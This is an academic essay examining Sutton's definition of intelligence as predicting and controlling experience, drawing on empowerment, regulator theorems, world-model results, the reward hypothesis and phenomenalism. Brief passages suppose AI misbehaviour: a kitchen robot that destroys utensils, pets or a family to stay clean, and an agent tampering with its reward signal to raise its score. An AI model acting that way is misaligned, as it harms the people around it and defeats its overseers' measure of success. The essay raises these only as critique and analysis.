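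The reverse happens in A, where an agent that always presses button 1 earns the maximum reward without looking at the light or predicting anything. Someone with its log file could predict the light from the presses. In general, a bit of empowerment means that actions give a bit of information about observations, but the agent doesn't have to use that information.

The standards of control also conflict. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so in A it is 1 bit both for an agent that keeps the light on and for one that keeps it off. If we instead measure how much information an agent's actual presses give about the light, both agents score 0, for the same reason that a constant light has no predictive information. A good thermostat has the same problem, since the better it holds the temperature, the less we can learn from the temperature about what the heater is doing.

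All these scores also depend on the world. No agent, however intelligent, has any empowerment in B or C. Abel and colleagues note that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, but filling the tank doesn't make the driver more intelligent. The experiential definition therefore has to separate what the agent contributes from what its body and surroundings allow, and counting the agent's bits of influence or its reward doesn't do this.

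### Plasticity and empowerment

The world also influences the agent. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the maximum amount of information its observations can carry into its later actions, given a set of environments it might be in. An agent has no plasticity if it always presses the same button, follows a fixed sequence, or consults only a clock.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In the paper's framework, an agent turns a history of signals into an action, and an environment turns a history of signals into an observation. These are mathematically the same kind of object, so we can swap the labels. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play poker, and Alice's actions are Bob's observations. The more chips Alice has, the more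 bets she can make. This increases her empowerment and also Bob's plasticity, which is how much his play can respond to hers.

They also prove a trade-off between the information that flows from actions to observations and the information that flows back. The two flows add up to the information that a stretch of actions shares with a stretch of observations, and this total can't exceed what the signals can carry, which is one bit per step in the lamp worlds. Over ten steps in A, an agent that presses at random puts 10 bits into the light and takes none from it. In C, an agent that copies the light it has just seen with every press takes in close to 10 bits and puts in none.

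Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the far-left room, the lever does nothing and a coin flip determines whether the light is on. The lever is more likely to work in each room further right, until the mouse has full control in the last one. If the coin's bias slowly drifts, a mouse that stays in the last room will never find out, because its lever determines everything it sees.

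This isn't a trade-off between prediction and control, because plasticity counts any influence of observations on actions, sensible or not. The agent that copies coin flips in C has a great deal of plasticity and still can't predict the next flip. An agent in D needs only 1 bit, to read the light once at the start, and can then keep the light on forever. By the theorem, no agent can have the maximum of both quantities over the same stretches of time. An agent can still alternate between learning and steering, as the authors point out, and have enough of each for the task.

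### The good regulator theorem

The experiential definition would be much stronger if a theorem showed that good control requires prediction. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* seemed to prove something like this, but its theorem, which is still influential, proves much less than its title states.

Conant and Ashby consider a system, a regulator that acts on it, and an outcome that depends on both. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome's entropy as low as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, so a light that is always on has an entropy of 0, and a light turned on or off by a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes their theorem as showing that, for at least one of the simplest regulators that achieve the minimum, the response is a fixed function of the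 system's state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

World A shows how little this requires. Always pressing button 1 counts as a model because it is a fixed function of the light, assigning the same press to "on" and "off", even though it contains no information about the lamp. Always pressing button 2 counts as well, since a light that is never on also has zero entropy, so a "good" regulator may keep the light permanently off.

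The word "every" in the theorem's title is wrong too. Suppose we add a third button to A that does the same as button 1. An agent that chooses between these two at random keeps the light on perfectly, but its response isn't a fixed function of anything. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only some good regulators, and that even on its own terms it doesn't strictly show what its title says.

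Virgo and colleagues then prove a version that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. They start with an agent, an environment, and a set of good situations, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is some group of good situations that it never leaves once it has entered. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with that internal state in the group, and treat the list as the agent's beliefs. They prove that these beliefs change as a reasoner's would after each action and sensor reading, and that they always imply that the situation is good.

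Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so an observer must always attribute the same belief to it, roughly "the door is in one of the positions I can hold". Similarly, the agent that always presses button 1 in A is always attributed the belief that the light is on. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast them with a detective's model, which changes with every clue. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Their theorem is correct and general, but since it applies to doorstops, it can't show that good control requires prediction in any sense that matters for intelligence.

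### What an agent must know to cope with change

More recent theorems assume more than success at one task. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that must keep making good decisions when someone changes how its world works. The agent knows what the change is but gets no chance to practise. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

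The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose an agent gets a reward for guessing correctly whether a hidden lamp is on, and we want to use its guesses to work out q, the lamp's usual chance of being on. We tell the agent that we will force the lamp off with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The chance that the lamp is on is then (1 − m)·q, and the best guess switches from "on" to "off" when this falls below one half. If the agent switches at m = 3/8, then q must be 1/2 ÷ 5/8, or 0.8. Interfering with the lamp's causes in the same way reveals how each of them affects it.

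Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems, if an agent decides optimally under changes to every variable in its environment, its decisions reveal the full causal structure of everything that affects its reward. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions reveal an approximate version of that structure. Having to cope with changes to every variable is a demanding condition.

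A bigger limitation for the experiential definition is that the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as diagnosis and classification. The authors expect they could extend it, but as it stands it is about agents that judge their world correctly, while controlling one's inputs means changing them.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

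In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions change the world. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state at every step and doesn't act randomly.

We can give the agent any goal made up of a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to carry out a list of repairs or else find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

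The result is that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the world's rules. For the probability P that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 1/2 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201. For an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as an optimal one, the error is at most 0.2 at a depth of 51. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.02, twice P itself, so even an optimal agent might not be able to tell whether the event ever happens.

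The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that in a faulty version of A, pressing button 1 when the light is off turns it on only 70% of the time. We ask the agent to try this 20 times and to bet on the result with its first press. Pressing button 1 first is a bet that the light will come on at most k times, and pressing button 2 first is a bet that it will come on more than k times. The agent succeeds if its bet is right. "More than k" is more likely when k is 13 or less, and "at most k" is more likely when k is 14 or more. A good agent therefore switches its first press from button 2 to button 1 when k reaches 14, and 14 out of 20 gives us the 70%.

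An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need this knowledge. It should press button 1 to turn the light on immediately, whether that button works 70% of the time or always, and button 2 to keep the light off. Its choices are the same in either case, so we can't infer the probability from them. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, we can't derive useful limits on the world's probabilities from the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent.

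They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the world's rules with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the formula predicts. This suggests that the result doesn't require agents to be reliable at everything, at least in small worlds.

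*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The theorem also holds for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2. Above that, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or goal and still meet the standard without revealing anything. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't act randomly, so these agents need to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

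The theorem holds even if the agent can't see the whole state, and even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent can achieve such a goal without noticing, but it has to know the hidden probabilities to place its bets well. Cifuentes points out that if we state the goals in terms of observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world the agent's choices would then reveal.

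The experiential definition is about this kind of goal. If observations show everything, as in the lamp worlds, controlling experience is the same as controlling the world, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies directly. If observations hide part of the world, nobody has yet proved how much an agent must know to control its observations. Cifuentes also warns that the proof for hidden states may fail if speed matters, because it relies on an agent that wanders at random until it reaches the right state, which takes longer than most real agents can wait.

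The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Still, it is stronger than a looser claim that is now common. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), for instance, remarks that one can view even action policies as implicitly containing a model of the world. If every policy contains a model, then so does "always press button 1", which raises the same problem as the doorstop. The theorem requires that someone can recover accurate probabilities from the agent's behaviour, which nobody could do with that policy.

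### Control without a model

Many controllers, such as the heating loop, work well without forecasting or anything that looks like a model. Rafiee and Sutton cite Pengi, a 1987 program in which perception triggered action directly, as evidence that competent behaviour doesn't need an explicit model of the world. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots produced coherent behaviour from many simple routines linking sensors to movement. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since an agent can always look again.

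One reply is that these controllers make implicit predictions. The heating loop always leaves the room slightly below 20 degrees. Engineers remove this gap by adding a running total of past errors to the output. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies exactly the heat that the room loses to the cold outside. The total is in effect a record of the disturbance, and relying on it amounts to predicting that the weather will stay the same. The internal model principle, a result from control theory, generalises this. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* summarises it, perfect regulation against a whole class of disturbances requires the controller to contain a copy of the process that produces them.

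Predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which each level of processing predicts the activity of the level below, also blurs the boundary between reacting and predicting. *Predictive Coding* (2022) reports that for simple linear models it is equivalent to PID control, a standard engineering method that responds to the present error, the total of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. So it is correct to describe the same controller either as reacting to errors or as predicting its inputs. But the internal model principle applies only to perfect control. The heating loop without the running total still holds the room within a third of a degree, which is good control by most people's standards.

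Explicit prediction becomes valuable when feedback is slow. If you feel the water in a shower one step late and adjust it by exactly the error you feel, the temperature never settles. When the water starts 1 degree too hot, the error at successive steps is 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. Correcting only a quarter of the error you feel each time reduces it to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.31 over the next three steps. If you instead remember the adjustment you have just made and predict its effect, you can reach the right temperature after one step.

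Prediction also matters when the agent doesn't know which world it is in. "Always press button 1" earns the full reward in A, but in D it makes the light alternate and earns 1/2. "Press 1 when the light is off and 2 when it is on" earns the full reward in D, but in A it also makes the light alternate. Each rule works only because its author knew the wiring, and no rule based only on the present light works in both worlds. An agent that might be in either has to try something, such as pressing button 2 when the light is on, and remember whether the light went out. After that it can earn the full reward, but only because it has learned what its buttons do.

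Prediction and control are therefore separate abilities, because an agent can hold one input steady in one familiar world without predicting anything, and can predict everything in a world where it controls nothing. They are linked in agents that pursue many long-term goals or have to adapt to new worlds. The theorems show that such agents must have learned a good deal about what would happen if they acted differently. This is a reason for the experiential definition to include both abilities, as long as "control" means the ability to bring about many different outcomes on demand, and not just to keep a room at 20 degrees.

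## Reward, goals and the charge of circularity

In lamp world A, an agent that keeps the light on and one that keeps it off can be equally good at predicting and determining what they see. They differ only in the reward they receive. Control is always directed at a goal, so the experiential definition needs a standard of success. The definition sets that standard by choosing one number in the agent's experience, the reward, for the agent to maximise.

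Prediction can't provide this standard. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, point out that learning to predict can help an agent understand its experience but doesn't give it a principle for choosing actions. A target value, such as a thermostat setting, does provide one. In Stephen Hanson's interview for AIhub, *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton says that a system that holds a quantity steady has instructions about what to do, whereas a reward maximiser has to find out for itself. Reward is also more general, because we can turn any target into a reward by subtracting a point for each degree of error.

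### The reward hypothesis

A single number is an adequate standard only if it can express the goals we care about. In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the total reward an agent can expect to receive.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The preferences don't mention the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

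- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: for the same agent, some lottery between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

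If a goal meets these conditions, we can give every history a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher average utility. We could then define the reward at each step as the change in utility. But that change might depend on the whole history, which is more than a limited agent can remember. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

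Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1. They prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where u is utility and h is the rest of the history.

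The goal "press the same button twice" breaks the fifth condition. After pressing button 1 the agent would rather press 1 than 2, and after pressing button 2 it would rather press 2 than 1. One of these first presses must reverse any preference the agent had between the two buttons on their own, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't do that. An easy fix is to have each observation also show the agent which button it pressed last, so that a Markov reward can be given for a match.

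### Goals that no reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must choose a reward that leads a learning agent, Bob, to do it. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob could take. For each kind, they prove that there are tasks and worlds for which no Markov reward works. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where Bob's state is just his position.

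Lamp world B, where the light alternates whatever Bob presses, shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice wants Bob to press one button when the light is off and the other when it is on, but doesn't mind which button goes with which state. Let the rewards for buttons 1 and 2 be a and b when the light is off, and c and d when it is on. Over two steps, the two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, while the two policies that always press the same button earn a + c and b + d. The earnings of each pair of policies add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

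Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, there were some tasks that reward could not express. Reward could express a smaller share of tasks when the acceptable policies were less alike. The paper also gives an efficient method for finding a suitable reward whenever one exists. But a task that has a suitable reward in each of two worlds may have no single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know which world Bob will be in.

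Bowling and colleagues object to describing goals as lists of acceptable behaviour. If the goal already specifies what to do in every situation, the agent only has to carry it out, which takes little intelligence. They also reject one of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which Alice prefers one policy to another because of what it would do in a state that neither ever reaches. They hold that policies that produce the same histories are equally good.

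Some ordinary goals also fail the older conditions. Suppose a delivery firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average emissions to at most 10 units a day. Lorries earn 8 but emit 12, so the firm prefers vans, which earn 5 and emit 10. If a coin toss decides each day whether the firm opens, lorries earn 4 and emit 6 on average, while vans earn 2.5 and emit 5. Both options now meet the limit, so the firm prefers lorries. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can violate continuity too.

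Completeness is also open to doubt, because someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy and still not be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can express only goals whose values we can always compare and measure on a common scale. The experiential definition has the same restriction. It works for an agent that trades speed against fuel, but not for one that treats two values as incomparable.

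### Reward as an explanation of abilities

Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, suggest that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, memory and language, arise because they help an agent maximise reward. This claim is different from the reward hypothesis. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them in wind and rain, remember where it hid them, and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places.

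Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go. It received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Researchers had previously worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero became good at all of them and discovered new openings. They accept that Go is far narrower than the natural world, and they don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn in richer environments. Sutton told Hanson that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it.

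"Reward is enough" suggests that the choice of reward may matter little in a rich enough world. An agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools and found a company.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an intelligent agent needs several rewards. Silver and colleagues had suggested that one number could represent a weighted combination of objectives, but weights can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for food and safety. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme policies has a weighted score of at least 5, while the balanced one has 4. A single number can still favour the balanced policy if it isn't a weighted combination, for example if the agent receives the lower of its two scores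 at the end.

Strict priorities are harder to capture with rewards. If we penalize a taxi 1,000 points for a collision, it will accept an extra one-in-a-million risk, which loses 0.001 points on average, to save time worth 0.01 points. A passenger who puts safety absolutely first would refuse, and no finite penalty reproduces that preference. The preference violates continuity, so Bowling and colleagues would say it falls outside the reward hypothesis, while Vamplew and colleagues would call that exclusion the problem with the hypothesis.

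Their evidence from biology creates more difficulty for the experiential definition. Evolution may optimise one thing, reproductive success, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, company and sex. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait hours or days, and separate systems in the body handle them. If this evidence is right, an animal's experience may contain no single number to maximise. The definition could allow for several rewards, but it would then need a way to rank an agent that is better at finding food against one that is better at staying safe.

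Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises Silver and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. They expect the robot to learn to perceive utensils, remember where they are and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov answers that it could also destroy the utensils, the pets and the whole family, so its designer has to add rules and check them again whenever a parakeet or a toddler joins the household. This is a strong argument against building a robot that way, but a weaker one against the claim about intelligence, because a robot that outwits a family to keep its kitchen clean may be very intelligent.

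Glukhov also argues that the theory revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli and reinforcement. Silver and colleagues say that the theory differs from behaviourism because their agents build and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states. When Hanson raised behaviourism, Sutton answered that reinforcement learning studies the algorithms inside the mind, while behaviourists, as he understood them, refused to discuss what was inside it.

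### When a system has a goal

Sutton starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The word "computational" excludes advantages such as strong legs or a full fuel tank. But the definition leaves open what it means to have a goal.

In the 2016 essay, Sutton answers, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that having a goal is a stance an observer takes towards a system and not really a property of the system itself. A system has a goal for an observer who can understand it more usefully by its outcomes than by its mechanism. A thermostat has a goal for a homeowner, who does best to think of it as keeping the room at a certain temperature, but not for the person repairing it, who needs to know how its parts work.

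The heating loop from perceptual control theory shows why each is right. With a target of 20 degrees and an outdoor temperature of −10, the room settles at 19.7. The homeowner's description, "it keeps the room at 20", is wrong by 0.3 degrees and requires no knowledge of the weather or the wiring. If a wire breaks, the strength of the loop falls to zero, and the repairer's equations correctly predict that the room will cool to the outdoor temperature. The homeowner's description is then wrong by 30 degrees.

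Sutton's other example is a chess program. A weak player can best predict it by assuming that it wants to checkmate them. Its programmer, who knows that it doesn't look very far ahead, may predict it better by thinking about how it works, and may beat it that way.

### Whether everything maximises something

Sutton told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Critics can object that this definition excludes almost nothing, because almost any behaviour maximises some reward. For any given policy, we can define a reward that is 1 whenever the agent follows the policy and 0 otherwise. Even a rock perfectly maximises a reward for sitting still. Abel and colleagues identified tasks that are impossible to express as a reward, but these don't block the objection, because nearly all of them require a reward that favours several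 policies at once or ranks them.

Glukhov raises a version of this problem for economics. The typical innovator can expect little money from innovating, and the typical criminal would earn more from honest work. To save the theory that both maximise reward, one can add "calling" or "personal fulfillment" to the innovator's rewards. Glukhov argues that one then cannot say what innovators are maximising, or how they know they are maximising it.

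Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they answer that their claim is much stronger because it concerns abilities that appear without being directly rewarded. If an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles learns to recognise objects, that explains why perception is useful, whereas rewarding an agent for naming objects correctly does not.

The best way for a definition of intelligence to avoid circularity is to choose the reward before looking at the behaviour. In world A, only light earns a reward, so an agent that always presses button 2 gets the lowest possible score. Calling it a perfect maximiser of darkness doesn't change that score, because darkness earns no reward. Bowling and colleagues' separation of the goal from the environment also helps. If the goal is only that the light should be on, the agent still has to find out which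 presses achieve it.

The reward must also be hard enough to earn. An agent that gets a point for every press of button 1 needs no intelligence to collect it, and neither does the rock. Under McCarthy's definition, these successes show almost no intelligence because they involve almost no computation. The experiential definition can address the problem by testing the agent in different worlds with the same reward. "Always press button 1", for example, earns the full reward in A but not in D. This is like William James's test of whether the frog finds another way around the jar. The score will then depend on which worlds and rewards we include. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter make this choice in their measure of intelligence by averaging over a vast range of worlds.

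The circularity objection defeats any version of the definition that lets us pick the reward after seeing what the agent did, but not a version with a fixed reward and a variety of worlds. Even then, the agent might still raise its score by tampering with the reward signal.

### Whether the definition relies on itself

The wording of Sutton's essay suggests a different circularity, though this is our reading of the text and not an argument that Glukhov or Vamplew and colleagues make. Sutton writes that a goal-seeking system is one that is most usefully "understood (predicted, controlled)" by its outcomes. Prediction and control are also the two abilities that make up intelligence on the experiential definition. If we combine this account of goals with that definition, an agent's intelligence depends on its success at a goal, and its having a goal depends on an observer who predicts and controls.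 We have then explained the agent's intelligence in terms of the observer's intelligence.

The word "usefully" makes this worse. A description is useful for some purpose, so the observer must have a goal too. On Sutton's account, for the observer to have a goal is for someone to find it useful to understand the observer in terms of outcomes. That second observer also needs a goal, and so on without end.

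We can answer the first part of the circularity charge because prediction and control can be defined without mentioning intelligence. Squared error measures how well someone predicts a room's temperature, and empowerment measures how much influence an agent has. Both are defined in ordinary mathematics, and an observer doesn't have to be intelligent to use them. A simple program could record the errors of the homeowner's and the repairer's descriptions and report which was more accurate.

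The program also stops the regress if we replace "useful" with a fixed standard. For example, we could ask which description predicts better from a given amount of information about the system. Someone still has to choose the standard, as with any measurement, but the definition no longer needs an endless series of observers.

This leaves goals relative to observers, as Sutton intends. Awkwardly, a chess program can then lose its goal, and therefore its intelligence, once its author understands it well enough, even though it still plays exactly the same moves. Likewise, a neuroscientist with a perfect model of someone's brain might not need to refer to that person's goals, but we wouldn't say the person had become less intelligent. This dependence on the observer could be acceptable for the word "goal", but it fits poorly with how people use the word "intelligent".

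The experiential definition can avoid the problem because it doesn't need Sutton's account of goals. Its standard of success is the reward signal, which is part of the agent's experience whether or not anyone is watching. We can find the variable that holds the reward in a robot, but it is much less clear what to look for in an animal. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) remarks that even if the reward hypothesis holds for people, it isn't obvious on what basis our bodies generate the signal. If we have to infer the reward from behaviour, the definition again depends on an observer's judgement. It therefore avoids the circularity for machines with a known reward, but less clearly for animals and people.

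### Where the standard of success comes from

If a designer writes the reward function, the agent succeeds or fails by someone else's standard. Glukhov objects that the agent's intelligence is then borrowed. To train a robot to clean a kitchen, someone has to know what a clean kitchen is, which methods are unacceptable and how to weigh cleanliness against time. Every rule or example they give the robot puts human intelligence into the learning process that was supposed to explain intelligence.

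Rafiee and Sutton separate two questions that this charge runs together. One is whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and the other is whether its criteria for success come from itself. They compare several kinds of system:

| System | How it evaluates its behaviour | Where the criteria come from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | It doesn't; people provide the correct answers | The labelled data |
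| Classical planning | It checks whether it has met a stated condition | Goals that people specify in advance |
| Feedback control | It compares its present state with a target at every moment | A target or cost that people specify |
| Reinforcement learning | It judges whole courses of action by their consequences, including delayed ones | A reward function that people specify |

Reinforcement learning agents can therefore measure their own performance, but they still don't set the standard. Rafiee and Sutton describe several attempts to make the standard less external and conclude that none achieves full autonomy. In one of these, intrinsic motivation, an agent gets an internal reward for becoming better at predicting or controlling part of its environment.

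Their idea of full autonomy comes from enactivism, a view in cognitive science that minds exist through a living body's active engagement with its world. Enactivists start from the fact that a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. Some events help it continue and others threaten it, so things can go well or badly for it without anyone else defining success. Enactivists hold that an agent's standards must arise from its need to maintain itself, so a reward signal chosen by a programmer can't supply them.

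One reply is that an outside source of reward needn't be another mind. In reinforcement learning, the agent is only the part that makes decisions, so its body belongs to the environment. A squirrel's hunger therefore comes from outside the agent, though it is still the squirrel's. Natural selection shaped the squirrel's drives without understanding anything, so reward doesn't always require an intelligent designer. This answers the charge of circularity for animals.

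For machines, the answer depends on how much the designer puts into the reward. The rules for a safe kitchen robot contain a great deal of human knowledge, whereas AlphaZero's reward depended only on who had won, and its designers didn't tell it which positions to aim for. The LessWrong post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* similarly distinguishes a measure of success from the states an agent tries to reach. According to the post, we can't simply give an agent target states, because agents mostly learn them through training. So even if a designer chooses the measure of success, the agent may still have to discover which states are worth aiming for.

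The enactivist view explains what makes a goal an agent's own better than it explains what makes an agent intelligent. Someone who takes up chess because a parent insisted can become as good as someone who chose the game. People also risk their lives for causes, and self-maintenance alone does not easily explain their standards of success. A defender of the experiential definition can accept that today's machines lack goals of their own and still compare how well they pursue the goals they are given.

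It is also unclear what would satisfy an enactivist. Suppose a robot gets its reward from its battery level and stops working if the battery runs out. Its reward tracks something it needs to keep working, but a designer still chose the battery and connected it to the reward. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned, and leave the question open.

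## Whether knowledge of the world can be stated as predictions of experience

Under the experiential definition, knowledge counts toward an agent's intelligence only if it helps the agent predict or control its own signals. But "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" seems to be about a tower and a city rather than anyone's sensations, and it would still be true if nobody ever looked at the tower again. Critics can therefore object that the definition is too subjective, because it treats knowledge of the world as if it were knowledge of oneself. Sutton replies that knowledge of the world is itself about experience.

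### From sensors to facts about experience

In the talk on sensorimotor experience, Sutton argues in three steps:

1. An agent gains information about the world only through its sensors, and affects the world only through its actions.
2. So an agent knows the world only through its experience.
3. So everything an agent knows about the world is a fact about its experience.

He considers the first step true by definition and the conclusion inescapable. He leaves out mathematics because it would be true in any world. He says that some knowledge may be built in rather than learned from experience, but that it is still about experience.

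That last reply weakens the argument. If a designer installs a map of a building in a robot, the map didn't arrive through the robot's sensors. The first two steps then give no reason to think the map is about the robot's experience.

Even for knowledge that does arrive through the sensors, the third step moves from how an agent knows something to what the knowledge is about. Seismologists know that the Earth's outer core is liquid because certain earthquake waves don't pass through it. Their evidence comes from instruments at the surface, but they discovered a fact about the core. The first two steps do support a weaker conclusion, that anything an agent learned through its sensors must have made some difference to the agent's experience.

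Even facts about experience are not always predictions of it. In lamp world C, a fair coin sets the light at every step. An agent there might remember that the light was on at step 3, but this doesn't help it predict any later light, because the tosses are independent. So the agent knows something that isn't a prediction, although Sutton's slogan is that to know is to predict experience.

Sutton's essay *Subjective Knowledge* is more cautious and still treats the physical world as the best hypothesis for explaining experience. Suppose someone feels a room get hot while the thermometer shows no change. The feeling and the sight of the thermometer are both data, and "the room stayed the same but I have a fever" explains both. But the fever explains the feeling only because it is a condition of the body and not just the feeling itself. Someone who knows they have a fever therefore knows something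 about their body, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all their knowledge is about experience.

The two positions are compatible if we read the claim loosely, as Sutton allows. One of his fourteen principles of experience-oriented intelligence is that all world knowledge "can be well thought of as predictions of experience". He adds that "is" in these principles can mean "insight can be gained by thinking of it as". On that reading, the claim is advice to researchers and leaves open what sentences about Paris mean.

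### What an agent can check

The practical motive for this advice is the verification principle. If an AI system can't check what it knows, people have to keep its knowledge correct. Sutton points out that it is easy to say "there is a book on the table" but very complicated to spell out even part of how one would check it, such as what one would see and feel while picking the book up. "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" is just as short, but checking it requires routines for finding the stairs, opening doors, getting past people and recognising the lunchroom.

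Besides routines, a robot needs a way to check their results. It could have a complete procedure for reaching the lunchroom, described entirely in sensor readings and motor commands, but no test of whether it had arrived. Sutton thought most robots in 2001 had this defect. A robot might label something a doorway, fail to get through it, and never use the failure to correct its doorway detector.

A program can also verify one part of its knowledge but not another. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, checked its choice of move by searching ahead, but it scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring formula.

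The verification principle doesn't depend on the claim that all knowledge is about experience, and it is much easier to defend. Even if a robot's belief is about the book itself, the robot can correct that belief only if the book's absence would sometimes change the signals it receives. If someone tells the agent in world A that a second lamp is sealed in a box, and no button press or light ever depends on that lamp, the agent can't find out whether this is true. The principle therefore requires useful knowledge to have consequences for experience, but not to consist of those consequences.

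### Objects as possible experiences

Decades before Sutton, philosophers tried something close to his programme, called phenomenalism. Bolender's *Factual Phenomenalism* describes several versions. On one, physical objects consist of the data of immediate perception; on another, they are permanent possibilities of sensation; on a third, statements about objects mean the same as certain statements about sensory experience. On all of them, facts about objects depend wholly on facts about experience.

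The version about meaning is the closest to Sutton's plan to express all knowledge in terms of sensation and action. It is attractive because it explains how we can know about objects. If "there is a book on the table" just means that we would have certain experiences, then we can find out from experience whether it is true. The obvious difficulty is that a book can be on the table when no one is there to see it. Phenomenalists answer that the statement is conditional and means that someone would see the book if they looked.

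The American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis worked this idea out in detail in a book of 1946. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, his conditionals have the form:

If S and A, then probably E

S is a sensory cue, A is an action and E is the experience that follows. Lewis describes all three as they appear to the person, so A is "I seem to reach out" rather than "my hand moves". For example, "a sheet of paper lies before me" implies that if I seemed to feel paper and seemed to tear it, I would probably seem to see or feel torn paper. It also implies indefinitely many other conditionals, and together these make up its meaning.

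A general value function has much the same structure, with a state, a policy and a signal in place of S, A and E. The main difference is that Lewis was analysing what people mean, while Sutton wants something a machine can learn.

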